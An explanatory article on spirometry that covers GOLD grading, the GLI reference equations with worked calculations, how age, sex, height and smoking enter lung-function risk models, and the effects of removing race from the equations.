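# Age, sex, height and smoking status in spirometry-based risk models: physiology, bias and subgroup checks

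## What spirometry measures and why risk models ask about the patient

Spirometry is a breathing test that measures how much air a person can blow out and how fast. Doctors use it to detect, grade and monitor lung disease, especially chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting obstruction of airflow. The operator also enters the patient's age, sex and height, which the software needs to work out whether a value is low. Statistical models that use the test to estimate the risk of disease or death usually take the same facts, often with smoking status added. These are called demographic inputs, a term that by convention includes height and smoking status. They can make a result more accurate, but they can also carry an error about a whole group of people into the result of each person in it, and the same input may well do both.

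### The forced breath

The patient fills their lungs completely, blows the air out as hard and fast as possible, keeps blowing until no more comes out, and then breathes back in at full speed. *Standardization of Spirometry 2019 Update* (Graham, Steenbruggen and colleagues, 2019), the joint technical standard of the American and European lung societies, allows up to 15 seconds for breathing out and calls for the operator to coach loudly throughout. Full inflation is unpleasant, and a patient who looks comfortable has probably not reached it. In a survey of 1,760 people who had taken the test, 31% rated having to keep blowing when nothing seemed to come out as a moderate or serious problem.

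Spirometry results depend on the patient's effort. Most of the variation between blows comes from not filling the lungs completely, stopping early, or blowing with uneven force. The operator therefore collects at least three blows, and in anyone older than six, the two best values of each measure must agree within 0.15 litres.

The full recording, called a spirogram, can be drawn in two ways. A plot of volume against time climbs steeply and then flattens as exhalation ends. A plot of flow against volume rises to a peak almost at once and then slopes down to zero, which shows the first second in more detail. In COPD, that downward slope tends to look scooped.

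The curve gives two volumes, both in litres. FEV1 is the air exhaled in the first second, and FVC (forced vital capacity) is the total exhaled. Because nobody reaches full flow instantly, the software extends the steepest part of the volume–time curve backwards in a straight line and starts the first second where that line meets the time axis. The FEV1/FVC ratio is around 0.8 in healthy young adults. Narrowed airways slow the air, which lowers FEV1 a good deal. They also trap air in the lungs, which lowers FVC, but by less, so the ratio drops.

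### From the curve to a diagnosis

The usual definition of COPD comes from the Global Initiative for Chronic Obstructive Lung Disease (GOLD), which revises its report every year. GOLD (2025) describes a condition with chronic symptoms, such as breathlessness and cough, in which damage to the airways or air sacs causes persistent and often worsening airflow obstruction. Main causes include tobacco smoke, polluted air at home, at work and outdoors, and lungs that never developed properly. GOLD (2026) estimates that 480 million people have COPD and 3.7 million die of it each year.

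To confirm COPD, GOLD requires an FEV1/FVC ratio below 0.7 after the patient has inhaled a bronchodilator, a drug that opens the airways. The patient should also have symptoms or a history of exposure consistent with COPD, since asthma and other diseases can produce the same low ratio. If the first result is between 0.6 and 0.8, GOLD recommends a second test on another day.

That rule uses no demographic inputs. Both volumes come from the same lungs, so body size largely cancels out. However, GOLD grades the severity of the obstruction by percent predicted, which is the measured FEV1 divided by the FEV1 expected of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, times 100. The expected value comes from a reference equation, a formula fitted to measurements of healthy people. Grade 1 is 80% or more, grade 2 is 50% to 79%, grade 3 is 30% to 49%, and grade 4 is below 30%.

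A patient with an FEV1 of 1.8 litres and an FVC of 3.2 litres has a ratio of 0.56, well below the 0.70 cutoff that applies to every patient. The grade, however, depends on the predicted FEV1. If the reference equation predicts 3.0 litres, the patient is at 60% of predicted, which is grade 2. If the patient is older or shorter and the equation predicts 2.2 litres, the same FEV1 is 82% of predicted, which is grade 1. A typing error in the height or sex field can therefore change a patient's grade without any change in the lungs. Graham and colleagues recommend measuring height without shoes, to a tenth of a centimetre, and recording birth sex rather than gender, because lung size is related to birth sex.

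The grade describes airflow and is only weakly related to symptoms. Joszt (2026) reported in *COPD’s Old Narrative Is Outdated, GOLD Leaders Say in 2027 Update* that GOLD's 2027 report restricts "mild" to the airflow grade.

The 0.7 rule doesn't account for age, which has caused more than thirty years of argument. Lungs lose elasticity with age, so the ratio falls even in healthy people. A fixed cutoff therefore flags too many older people and, by GOLD's own account, misses about 1% of young adults. The alternative is the lower limit of normal, the value below which 5% of healthy people of the same age, sex and height fall. This limit is a z-score of −1.645, meaning 1.645 standard deviations below the expected value.

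In March 2026 GOLD and the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), which produces the most widely endorsed reference equations, tried to settle the debate over the spirometry threshold. *Joint statement from GOLD/GLI regarding the use of spirometry* (Halpin, Stanojevic and colleagues) keeps the fixed ratio for confirming COPD in a patient whose history suggests it, and still allows the lower limit of normal for finding obstruction in wider populations. Halpin told Chipman (2026), in *GOLD and GLI end 30-year spirometry threshold debate*, that the argument is "largely irrelevant" because results on which the two rules differ almost always fall within the margin of error. Burney, Knox-Brown and Amaral (2026) disagreed in *The use of spirometry to define airflow obstruction and diagnose COPD*, replying that the fixed ratio's simplicity is no longer an advantage because almost every spirometer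 now calculates the lower limit automatically.

Halpin seems right about a single patient near the cutoff, whose diagnosis might change on a repeat test anyway. But the point doesn't apply to counting cases or training a model on them, because random error mostly averages out over thousands of people and a drift with age does not. One review, cited in *Health status and prognosis of COPD patients*, put worldwide prevalence among adults aged 30 to 79 at 10.3% by the fixed ratio and 7.6% by the lower limit, which is about a quarter fewer cases.

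### Three tasks that look alike

A clinical risk model takes facts about a patient and returns a number, usually the probability of a current condition or future event. It may be a short score sheet or a neural network that processes the whole breathing curve. In spirometry, these models and the simpler equations serve three different purposes, which are easy to confuse.

One task is to judge whether a measurement is abnormal, which only means comparing it with measurements from healthy people. An FEV1 with a z-score of −2 is unusually low for the patient's age, sex and height, but COPD, asthma or poor effort during the test could each explain it.

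Detecting present disease takes more than the comparison. The CAPTURE questionnaire, for instance, is meant to find people in family practices with undiagnosed COPD. In a Chinese study GOLD cites, it had good sensitivity for patients likely to need treatment. But detecting disease well doesn't necessarily help patients. In a trial in 100 American practices, giving some doctors their patients' scores did not significantly improve care or symptoms, though the COVID pandemic disrupted the trial.

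Models can also predict future events. Gadgil, Galanter and Negahdar (2024), in *Transformer-based Time-Series Biomarker Discovery for COPD Diagnosis*, trained a neural network on breathing curves from UK Biobank, a research database of about 500,000 volunteers. They trained it to predict whether a person would develop COPD after the test date, be admitted to hospital (which they used as a proxy for a flare-up) or die of COPD. The network took age, sex, height and smoking status as inputs along with the curve.

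The right use of an input depends on the task. A healthy 75-year-old man exhales less air in the first second than a healthy 35-year-old man of the same height. A tool that judges abnormality should adjust for age so that both men's results count as normal. A tool that predicts death within ten years should use age as a predictor, since it may be the most useful input it has. Percent predicted values already adjust for age, so they suit judging abnormality, but a mortality model that uses them without age as a separate input loses information.

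### How to score a model

Suppose a model estimates the chance that each of ten patients will be admitted to hospital in the coming year. Three are admitted, and the model had given them chances of 70%, 50% and 30%. It had given the other seven 60%, 40%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 5% and 5%.

AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Here, three patients with the outcome and seven without it make 21 pairs. The patient with a predicted risk of 70% ranks above all seven who stayed at home, the one at 50% ranks above six of them, and the one at 30% ranks above five. The model therefore ranks 18 of the 21 pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

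Calibration is the agreement between the predicted risk and how often the outcome occurs. The ten risks add up to 300%, or three expected admissions, and three happened, so on average the model is well calibrated. A model can rank patients well and still give risks that are badly wrong. If every risk here were halved, the ranking would stay the same and the AUROC would still be 0.86, but the risks would add up to only one and a half expected admissions when three occurred.

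To act on a risk, a clinic has to choose a decision threshold, the value above which it does something, such as book a follow-up. With the original risks and a threshold of 45%, the clinic flags three patients, two of whom go into hospital. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the outcome whom the threshold flags, is two out of three. Specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag, is six out of seven. Lowering the threshold to 25% raises sensitivity to three out of three but reduces specificity to five out of seven. Poor calibration does harm at this step, because with the halved risks and the 45% threshold, the clinic would flag nobody.

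*Optimal spirometry thresholds for the prediction of chronic airflow obstruction*, a multinational study of 3,057 adults, found AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.84 for predicting who would develop lasting obstruction. The FEV1/FVC cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity was a z-score of −1.336, looser than the usual −1.645. Its sensitivity was 78% and its specificity 72%, so it missed 22 in every 100 people who went on to develop obstruction and flagged 28 in every 100 who did not. Maximizing the sum gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, so a clinic more concerned about missed disease than unnecessary follow-up visits would choose another cut-off.

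Each of these scores compares the model with a label, the recorded outcome that it is trained to predict. In the toy example the label is an admission, which is fairly easy to count, but COPD cases are harder to count. Gadgil and colleagues took their COPD labels from family-doctor records, hospital records and the participants' own reports, so the label marks only people who have been diagnosed. In a pooled analysis of 30,874 people cited by GOLD, an estimated 81.4% of those whose spirometry showed COPD had never been diagnosed. The share in British records may differ, but wherever it is large, many people with COPD are labelled healthy in the training data, and the model's AUROC is higher if it gives them low risk scores.

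### What a demographic input does

The simplest use of a demographic input is to scale a measurement. Tall people have larger lungs. An FEV1 of 2.8 litres is unremarkable in a short woman of 60 and worrying in a very tall man of 30, so the value can't be interpreted without the patient's age, sex and height.

An input can also reflect a person's baseline risk, meaning their risk before spirometry is considered. COPD is more common after 40, in smokers and in men. One review cited by GOLD put worldwide prevalence between ages 30 and 79 at 14.1% in men and 6.5% in women. Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network on age, sex, height and smoking status alone, and it reached an AUROC of 0.817 for death from COPD and 0.801 for hospital admission. The FEV1/FVC ratio, the test's central measurement, reached 0.863 and 0.805 by itself, so for admissions the network ranked people about as well as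 the ratio did.

For developing COPD, the form scored 0.743 and the ratio 0.759, but this comparison is harder to interpret. Doctors know their patients' ages and smoking habits, and presumably send an older smoker for testing sooner than a young non-smoker. Some of the form's score may therefore reflect who gets diagnosed rather than who develops the disease.

Height can stand in for unmeasured factors such as childhood nutrition. Children who go hungry tend to become shorter adults, and poor nutrition can also limit their lung growth. The reference equation predicts smaller lungs for shorter people, so the result misses part of the damage. GOLD raises the same concern about race-specific reference values, which can make the effects of malnutrition and childhood illness on the lungs look normal.

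In a risk model, a patient's sex can act as a proxy for who gets tested. Joszt reports that Àlvar Agustí, who chairs GOLD's board, told the audience at the 2027 launch that medical schools used to teach COPD as a self-inflicted disease of male smokers. If doctors order spirometry with that picture in mind, the records will contain more male cases than differences in lung disease would explain, and a model trained on them will attribute the excess to sex. The bias could also run the other way, since in the pooled analysis of undiagnosed COPD, men with obstructed airways were more likely than women to have gone undiagnosed.

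Age probably serves three purposes at once in most models that include it. It scales the measurement, because lung function declines with age even in healthy people. It carries baseline risk, because older people are more likely to die whatever the state of their lungs. It also acts as a proxy for unrecorded exposure to smoke and dust, and for the chance of having been diagnosed, since younger people with COPD are less likely to have a diagnosis. A simple regression combines these effects in a single coefficient, so dropping age to remove the proxy effect also removes the other two.

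## How reference equations use age, height and sex

Older reference equations came from ordinary regression, with one formula for children and another for adults, and the two often gave different predictions at the age where one replaced the other. *Multi-ethnic reference values for spirometry for the 3–95 year age range* (Quanjer, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a boy 175 cm tall with an FVC of 4.2 litres. Under two well-known older formulas, his FVC is 97% of predicted at age 17.9 and 83% on his eighteenth birthday.

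The equations in that paper, GLI-2012, cover ages 3 to 95 continuously. GLI Global, the 2022 version that leaves out race, has the same structure. Both use separate formulas for males and females, so sex has no coefficient. The sex entered in the software determines which formula it uses, and all later calculations depend on that choice.

### Median, spread and skewness

The formula turns age and height into three numbers, M, S and L. M is the median, the value that half of healthy people of that age, sex and height exceed. S is the spread as a fraction of the median, so an S of 0.14 means one standard deviation is about 14% of M. L describes skewness. It equals 1 when healthy values form a symmetrical bell curve, and it is above 1 when low values spread further from the median than high ones.

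Statisticians call this the LMS method. Tim Cole introduced it in the 1980s, and it became a standard way to draw children's growth charts. *Age- and size-related reference ranges* (Cole, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2009) extended it to measurements that depend on body size as well as age.

Once the software has M, S and L, it compares the patient's measurement with them:

- Percent predicted = 100 × measured / M
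- z-score = ((measured / M)^L − 1) / (L × S)
- Lower limit of normal = M × (1 − 1.645 × L × S)^(1/L)

When L is 1, the z-score is the fractional difference between the patient's measurement and M, divided by S. A patient 28% below the median, with an S of 0.14, has a z-score of −2. The formula for the lower limit comes from setting the z-score to −1.645 and solving for the measurement.

Percent predicted uses M alone, so it does not account for how much healthy people vary. They vary most in early childhood and old age. With the GLI-2012 coefficients for white men, the lower limit of normal for FEV1 is 81% of predicted at age 25, 77% at 55 and 69% at 80. An 80-year-old man can therefore have an FEV1 at 72% of predicted and still be within the normal range. Quanjer and colleagues advise against using 80% of predicted as the limit for everyone.

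### The GLI Global coefficients for FEV1

In both GLI sets the median has this form:

M = exp(a + b × ln(height) + c × ln(age) + age spline)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and exp reverses it. Height is in centimetres and age in years, and the age spline is a correction that changes smoothly with age. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying, so the formula also reads M = e^a × height^b × age^c × e^spline. S has a similar formula without height. The file *R/getLMS_GLIgl.R*, part of a free spirometry package for the R programming language, lists the GLI Global coefficients for FEV1:

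| Term | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| M: constant a | −11.399108 | −10.901689 |
| M: height exponent b | 2.462664 | 2.385928 |
| M: age exponent c | −0.011394 | −0.076386 |
| S: constant | −2.256278 | −2.364047 |
| S: age exponent | 0.080729 | 0.129402 |
| L | 1.22703 | 1.21388 |

M and S each have an age spline to add as well.

Evidence supports multiplying the effects of height and age rather than adding them. Cole and colleagues compared the two approaches in 3,598 white children and adults from four centres. For FEV1 in the 1,621 males, the additive model did 56 points worse on a score that penalises each extra parameter by about 7 points. In a multiplicative model, ten years of ageing lowers expected FEV1 by the same percentage in a tall man as in a short man, which is more litres for the tall man. Quanjer and colleagues estimated that FEV1 in white men falls fastest at age 62, by 32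 to 46 millilitres a year depending on height.

**Height.** The exponents mean that a man 10% taller than another (176 cm rather than 160 cm, for example) has an expected FEV1 26.5% higher. For women the figure is 25.5%. Lung volume therefore grows more slowly than the cube of height, which would give a difference of 33% and would apply if tall people were exact enlargements of short ones. An error of one centimetre in recorded height moves the expected value by about 1.5%. Quanjer and colleagues cite differences of up to 6.9 cm between reported and measured height, which would move it by about 10%.

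GLI-2012 has lower height exponents, 2.22 for men and 2.12 for women, probably because its race terms account for some of the variation that GLI Global attributes to height. On average, people in the samples from Thailand, Taiwan and Hong Kong were shorter than those in other East Asian samples and blew out less air at a given height. Without race terms, the regression probably attributes part of that difference in air volume to height.

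**Age.** Lung function rises through childhood, peaks in early adulthood and then declines. No single power of age can follow that path, so the equations add a spline, and the age exponent means little without it. GLI distributes the spline as a look-up table in steps of a quarter of a year, and the software interpolates between them. GLI-2012 gives a white man 175 cm tall an expected FEV1 of 4.46 litres at 25 and 3.65 litres at 55. Precise age matters most in adolescence, when entering 14 instead of 14.9 lowers a boy's expected value by 4.7%, but many devices round age down to whole years.

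*Comparative predictive modeling of pediatric spirometry reference equations in Jordanian children* lists the splines among the reasons these models are hard to build without specialist statisticians and software.

**The constant.** The constant sets the overall level, but comparing the men's and women's constants doesn't show which sex has the larger predicted volume. The women's constant is larger, but the women's formula gives a smaller volume at the same age and height because the differences in the height and age exponents outweigh the difference in constants. At 55 years and 165 cm, the formulas without the spline term give 3.09 litres for a man and 2.65 litres for a woman.

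### One breath under two records

Take a patient aged 55 who is 165 cm tall and has an FEV1 of 2.2 litres. GLI-2012 is the better set for a calculation by hand, because from age 25 its spline also exists as a formula. The Global Lungs Initiative's *Implementing GLI 2012 lung function regression equations* (2015), a guide that GLI wrote for manufacturers under an earlier name, gives it. With x standing for age divided by 100, the splines for M are:

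- Men: 0.3901 − 1.0579x + 1.4743x² − 2.1077x³ − 0.1215x⁴ + 0.8873x⁵
- Women: 0.0552 + 1.6029x − 6.4845x² + 10.2723x³ − 9.8630x⁴ + 3.8802x⁵

GLI-2012 also has a term for each racial group except white people, who are the baseline, so setting those terms to zero gives the equation for white patients.

| Step | Record says male | Record says female |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −10.342 | −9.699 |
| Height exponent × ln(165) | 2.2196 × 5.106 = 11.333 | 2.1211 × 5.106 = 10.830 |
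| Age exponent × ln(55) | 0.0574 × 4.007 = 0.230 | −0.0270 × 4.007 = −0.108 |
| Age spline at x = 0.55 | −0.063 | −0.023 |
| Sum | 1.158 | 1.000 |
| M, the exponential of the sum | 3.18 litres | 2.72 litres |
| S | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| L | 1.227 | 1.154 |
| Percent predicted | 69% | 81% |
| z-score | −2.18 | −1.36 |
| Lower limit of normal | 2.45 litres | 2.09 litres |

This FEV1, like any other between 2.09 and 2.45 litres at this age and height, is abnormal if the patient is recorded as male and normal if recorded as female. Correcting for skewness moves the man's z-score by less than 0.1 from the −2.26 it would be if L were 1.

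Anyone recalculating the man's S should use the spline constant from the guide's table of coefficients, −1.6902. One of the guide's worked examples prints it as −1.6092, which would give him a z-score of −2.01.

Suppose the patient's FEV1/FVC ratio after a bronchodilator is below 0.70 and the history fits COPD. Both records then lead to the same diagnosis but to different GOLD grades, with the man in grade 2 at 69% of predicted and the woman in grade 1 at 81%. The woman is very close to the 80% boundary. If the operator typed 166 cm instead of 165, her expected FEV1 would rise to 2.75 litres, putting her at 79.9% of predicted and in grade 2, unless the software rounds to a whole number first.

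The European and American lung societies grade severity by z-score instead. Moffett, Bowerman and colleagues (2023) list the societies' bands in *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* as mild from −1.645 to −2.5, moderate from −2.5 to −4.0, and severe below −4.0. On this scale the man's FEV1 is mildly reduced and the woman's is normal.

GLI Global would reduce the shortfall for both patients, but the gap between them would remain. Its expected values are nearly identical to those of GLI-2012's "other" equation, according to *Breaking Barriers* (Bhakta, 2023), a lecture by a lung physician who helped lead the American Thoracic Society's committee on these tests. The "other" equation averages the four racial groups in GLI-2012 and is intended for people who belong to none of them or to more than one. It lowers both predicted medians by 7%, which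 puts the man at 74% of predicted with a z-score of −1.81 and the woman at 87% with a z-score of −0.93. GLI Global has wider limits of normal than the "other" equation, so the man would probably be nearer the lower limit than −1.81 suggests.

### Who is in the reference sample

The expected values in all these calculations come from a particular set of people. GLI received more than 160,000 records from 73 centres and used fewer than half of those records in the final equations. The largest exclusion was of 63,031 records from France, which Quanjer and colleagues dropped because their model needed ethnicity and France prohibits recording it. They dropped another 17,341 from India, Pakistan, Iran, Oman, the Philippines and South Africa, where the samples were too small or did not agree with any other group. They also left out 4,009 children from Mexico City, whose expected volumes were about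 8% higher than those of the other children in the white group.

After exclusions, 74,187 people from 26 countries remained. White people made up 77% of them and African Americans less than 5%. The other two groups came from North East and South East Asia. GLI Global uses all but two of these records, so it also lacks the French data. It no longer requires the patient's race, however.

Everyone in the sample had to be a lifelong non-smoker without respiratory symptoms, though the exact criteria vary between studies. *Evaluation of the global lung function initiative 2012 reference values for spirometry*, a Swedish test of the equations, allowed up to one pack-year of smoking (a pack a day for a year). It excluded people with ischaemic heart disease, rheumatic disorders, or a history of lung disease, breathlessness, cough or wheeze.

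The exclusions matter because the sample sets the level that counts as normal. Suppose half of the men in the sample had smoked, and smoking had lowered their FEV1 by 10% on average. The expected value in the example would drop by roughly 5%, from 3.18 to 3.03 litres, and the man's FEV1 would rise from 69% to 73% of predicted with no change in his lungs. Mixing smokers with non-smokers would also widen the spread and push the lower limit down further. Some researchers have still used broader samples. *Spirometry Reference Equations for Central European Populations* drew on 118,891 people, of whom 17% had a lung disease, and only 44% of the men and 59% of the women had never smoked.

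The "expected" value is the median for people who never smoked, felt well and lived near a participating laboratory, not an estimate of what the patient's own lungs could do before any illness. A man who started adult life 20% above the median can lose a fifth of his lung volume and still have about 96% of the predicted value. The expected values for older ages come from comparing older people with younger ones, rather than from following the same people over time. The apparent decline in FEV1 slows after 62, and Quanjer and colleagues suspect a survivor effect, since people who reach old age healthy enough to join the sample tend to have had good lungs.

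The lower limit for FEV1 is set so that 5% of the reference sample fall below it, so "abnormal" is relative to that sample. Checking several measures flags more people. Among the women in the sample, 10.4% were below the limit on at least one of FEV1, FVC and the FEV1/FVC ratio. For screening people without symptoms, Quanjer and colleagues therefore recommend a stricter limit, a z-score of −1.96, which reduces that share to 5.6%.

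### How a group's difference becomes normal

Fitting a formula to one group sets M to that group's median, so healthy women have a median z-score of 0 whatever determined their level of lung function. Suppose that years of cooking over smoky stoves had lowered the FEV1 of every woman in the sample by 5%. All of them would still qualify as healthy, because none smokes or has symptoms. Without the smoke, the expected value for the woman in the example would be 2.86 litres instead of 2.72. Her 2.2 litres would be 77% of predicted, which is grade 2, and her z-score would be −1.65, at the limit of normal. This loss would not appear in results from the actual equation, because the women in the comparison would have the same damage.

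Quanjer and colleagues describe z-scores as "free from bias due to age, height, sex and ethnic group". This is correct in the sense that the average z-score in the reference sample is close to 0 for each group that has its own formula or term. For the same reason, z-scores cannot reveal harm that a whole group shares.

African American men in the GLI-2012 sample had an FEV1 14.7% lower than white men of the same age and height, so the equation's race term lowered the expected value for every African American man by the same percentage. Bhakta gives the example of a 47-year-old woman, 165.1 cm tall, with an FEV1 of 2.0 litres. Her expected value is 2.53 litres under the African American equation, which makes her normal at 79% of predicted, and 2.94 litres under the white equation, which makes her abnormal at 68%. The gap between the male and female formulas in the earlier example is almost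 the same size, 14.6%. The arithmetic adjusts for both gaps in the same way, regardless of their causes, but whether sex belongs in the equation is a separate question.

The traditional explanation for racial differences in lung function was body shape. Black people have, on average, longer legs and a shorter trunk for the same standing height, which would leave less room for lungs. If this fully explained the difference, a lower expected value would be correct. *A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements* (2023) tested this by adding sitting height to the equation for 6,984 participants in an American health survey. Predictions became slightly more precise, but the differences between racial groups remained. Environment seems to account for at least part of these differences. Quanjer and colleagues cite a study in which people of Indian descent born and raised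 in the United States had higher lung function for their age and height than people born and raised in India. Bhakta lists premature birth, infections, poor nutrition, second-hand smoke and air pollution among the early influences on adult lungs. The entry criteria for the reference sample do not directly screen for any of these.

When a reference equation drops its terms for racial or ethnic group, the differences between groups become part of the shared median and spread. The Global Lung Function Initiative weighted the records for GLI Global so that each of the four groups counts equally, so one African American's record counts about as much as the records of sixteen white people. The median falls between the groups, and the limits of normal widen to cover the variation among them. Changing the groups or the weights would change the median and limits.

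Differences with no biological cause enter reference equations in the same way. Cole and colleagues found that median FEV1 in males differed by up to 7% between their four centres, after allowing for height and age. Large studies within one country have also disagreed because their spirometers differed. Pooling data from many centres reduces such errors, but not always enough. In 2020 the Global Lung Function Initiative withdrew and recalculated its equations for a related test, which measures how readily gas passes from the lungs into the blood, after someone noticed that women with low results were getting exceptionally low z-scores. The cause was probably a mix-up in the sex labels of one dataset of 541 people, in a collection of more than 12,000 measurements. The correction mainly affected women's z-scores and changed their percent predicted by only about 1% on average, so a check of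 percent predicted alone could easily have missed the error.

Reference equations can also predict values that are too low for a population, so that reduced lung function goes unnoticed. In *Applicability of the Global Lung Initiative 2022 Reference Equations*, healthy Jordanian adolescents, especially boys, had higher FEV1 and FVC than GLI Global predicts, and far fewer than the expected 5% fell below the lower limit. A Jordanian boy would therefore have to lose more lung volume than the equation assumes before the software flagged his result. For the FEV1/FVC ratio, the share below the limit was close to 5% in both sexes, so the mismatch affects the detection of small lungs much more than the detection of obstruction.

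## What happened when race was removed from the equations

The effect of removing a demographic input from a lung-function tool has been measured best for race. GLI-2012 and GLI Global were built from almost the same records of healthy people, so a researcher who knows a patient's age, sex, height, race and measured volumes can apply both sets of equations to the same measurements and see how the race term changed the result. Several teams have done this, the largest with data from several hundred thousand people.

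### Where the adjustment came from

Doctors were comparing the lung capacity of Black and white Americans by the 1850s, and defenders of slavery used the differences to justify it. Many laboratories later took 10–15% off the predicted volumes of patients of African or Asian ancestry (Hughes, 2024, *Ethnicity corrections in pulmonary function test reports*).

*Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) gives a large role to a 1974 study of 244 men without symptoms who had been exposed to asbestos at work. The study found no evidence that Black and white men needed different breathing capacity to reach the same level of exercise, but it did find that healthy Black men had smaller average lung volumes. The researchers stressed chest size as the reason and wrote that social and economic factors "may be unimportant". In 1984 the American Medical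 Association (AMA) added a fixed adjustment for Black people to its *Guides to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment*, a manual for rating injured workers. The American Thoracic Society (ATS) recommended one in 1986.

The race adjustment soon affected who could claim compensation. In the 1990s the manufacturer Owens Corning argued that Black workers from its asbestos plant in Baltimore could not join a lawsuit over lung damage because they did not meet the impairment criteria for Black people. The judge rejected race-based limits in March 1999, reversing his own earlier guidance.

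GLI-2012 estimated the race adjustment from data instead of using a round number. Its reductions in predicted FEV1 for African Americans, 14.7% for men and about 14% for women, were close to what laboratories had already been deducting.

### Four groups in one equation

If body shape explained the gap, an equation with better body measurements would not need race. In *A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements*, adding sitting height did not remove the gap. In *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea*, Non, Bailey and colleagues (2023) tried other body measurements in place of height in healthy people who had never smoked, and these did not remove it either. Chest dimensions might explain more, but nobody has yet produced a validated equation that uses them.

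In 2021 the European Respiratory Society (ERS) and the American Thoracic Society (ATS) advised against fixed race factors. In April 2023 the ATS recommended GLI Global for every patient, and the ERS endorsed the recommendation.

The GLI Global equations come from a regression without a race term, in which each healthy person's record is weighted by the inverse of their group's share of the sample so that the four groups count equally. Lovinsky-Desir, in *ATS Statement on the Use of Race and Ethnicity*, calls the result "race composite" because race determined the weights, even though the user no longer enters it.

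The weights in GLI Global, published in 2023, balance the four groups over the whole sample but not at each age. Graham, Marcoux and colleagues (2025) found in *Anomalous Differences Between the Global Lung Function Initiative 2023 and 2012 Spirometry* that white people, who have the largest predicted volumes, make up a growing share of the weighted sample from age 25 to 95. The fitted curve therefore mixes the effect of ageing with a change in who is being measured, which makes lung function appear to decline more slowly than it does. Between 65 and 95, the yearly percentage loss of FVC is 35% smaller in women and 26% smaller in men under GLI Global than under GLI-2012.

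For a woman over 78 of average height, GLI Global predicts a larger FVC than GLI-2012 does for any of its four groups, which a plain average of the four predictions could not do. In young people the error is in the opposite direction, because the white share of the weighted sample falls between ages 3 and 19. For a 19-year-old man, GLI Global predicts an FVC 450 millilitres below the GLI-2012 value for white men, so a real deficit in a tall, healthy-looking teenager is easier to miss. Graham and colleagues instead recommend the GLI-2012 "other" equation, which also does not require race and averages the groups separately at every age.

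### Why the predictions held and the classifications moved

The largest comparison, published in 2024, used data from 369,077 people in two rounds of a national American health survey, UK Biobank, a multi-ethnic American heart study and the US lung transplant waiting list. The researchers calculated each person's results with both GLI-2012 and GLI Global. They then extrapolated from the newer survey round to the 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79 who can produce a good spirometry test.

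Removing race from the equations could change whether 12.5 million people count as having a breathing impairment. The biggest change was in nonobstructive impairment (a low FEV1 or FVC with a normal FEV1/FVC ratio), which rose by 141% among Black people and fell by 69% among white people.

| Projected change under GLI Global | Black Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Nonobstructive impairment | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
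| COPD of GOLD grade 2 or worse | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Lung function too low for firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Moderate or severe work impairment rating | 638,000 more | 938,000 fewer |
| Veterans' disability pay per year | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

The firefighting row counts adults exposed to dust or fumes at work who would fail the lung criteria, most of whom will never apply to a fire department. The fixed 0.70 ratio used to confirm COPD has no race term, so the COPD row shows changes in severity grade among people who already meet the definition.

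Removing race hardly changed prediction. The researchers used z-scores from each set of equations to predict breathlessness, hospital admission, new lung disease and death, and compared the C statistics, which equal the AUROC for yes-or-no outcomes. The differences ranged from −0.008 to 0.011. GLI Global predicted overnight hospital admission slightly better (0.584 against 0.573) and death within 45 days on the transplant list slightly worse (0.564 against 0.573).

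These two results are compatible because AUROC depends on how a model ranks people, while a classification depends on which side of a cutoff each person falls. Moffett and colleagues found that GLI Global lowered the FEV1 z-scores of Black patients by 0.43 on average and raised those of white patients by 0.38. If everyone in each group moved by exactly that amount, the order within each group would stay the same, and only pairs of one Black and one white patient could swap places. In a population that is 15% Black and 85% white, about a quarter of pairs are mixed in this way. Most of those pairs are too far apart to swap, and some swaps improve the ranking while others worsen it.

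The share of people below the cutoff is much more sensitive to the shift. Among healthy people whose z-scores follow a bell curve, 5% of each group fall below −1.645 under their own equation. Lowering every Black person's z-score by 0.43 would put about 11% of them below that cutoff, while raising every white person's by 0.38 would leave about 2% below it.

Switching from GLI-2012 to GLI Global is roughly the same as keeping GLI-2012 and moving the z-score cutoff to about −1.2 for Black patients and −2.0 for white patients. In the 2024 comparison, GLI Global raised both true and false positives among Black participants and lowered both among white and Hispanic participants. An AUROC averages over every possible cutoff, so it can't show which of two cutoffs is better for a group.

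The near-equal AUROCs for new COPD are also weaker evidence than those from some other cohorts, because they come from UK Biobank, where 95% of participants are white. With so few pairs of participants of different races, almost any race term would have left the ranking largely intact.

### Whether the reclassified patients are ill

Moffett and colleagues studied 8,431 patients who had full lung testing at one American medical centre between 2010 and 2020. Under GLI Global, the share of Black patients with restriction (abnormally small lungs) rose from 26.8% to 37.5%, and the share of white patients fell from 22.6% to 18.0%. Obstruction barely changed in either group. Patients counted as restricted only if both FVC and total lung capacity were low, and the equation for total lung capacity was based only on data from white people. If healthy Black people do have smaller lungs for their height,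 the cutoff for total lung capacity was already too high for them, and 37.5% is an overestimate.

In *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, Vyas, Zhao and colleagues (2025) followed 24,662 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, 988 of them Black, who had at least two tests between 1997 and 2020. If the race-neutral equation, GLI Global, detects disease that the race-specific equations missed, Black patients whose FEV1 it moves from normal to abnormal should lose lung function about as fast as those whose FEV1 was abnormal under both.

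The 110 Black patients whom GLI Global moved from normal to abnormal lost 2.06% of their FEV1 a year, compared with 1.59% for Black patients who were normal under both equations and 1.89% for those who were abnormal under both. White patients whom GLI Global moved from abnormal to normal lost 1.82% a year, which was close to the 1.97% lost by those who stayed normal and less than the 2.45% lost by those who stayed abnormal.

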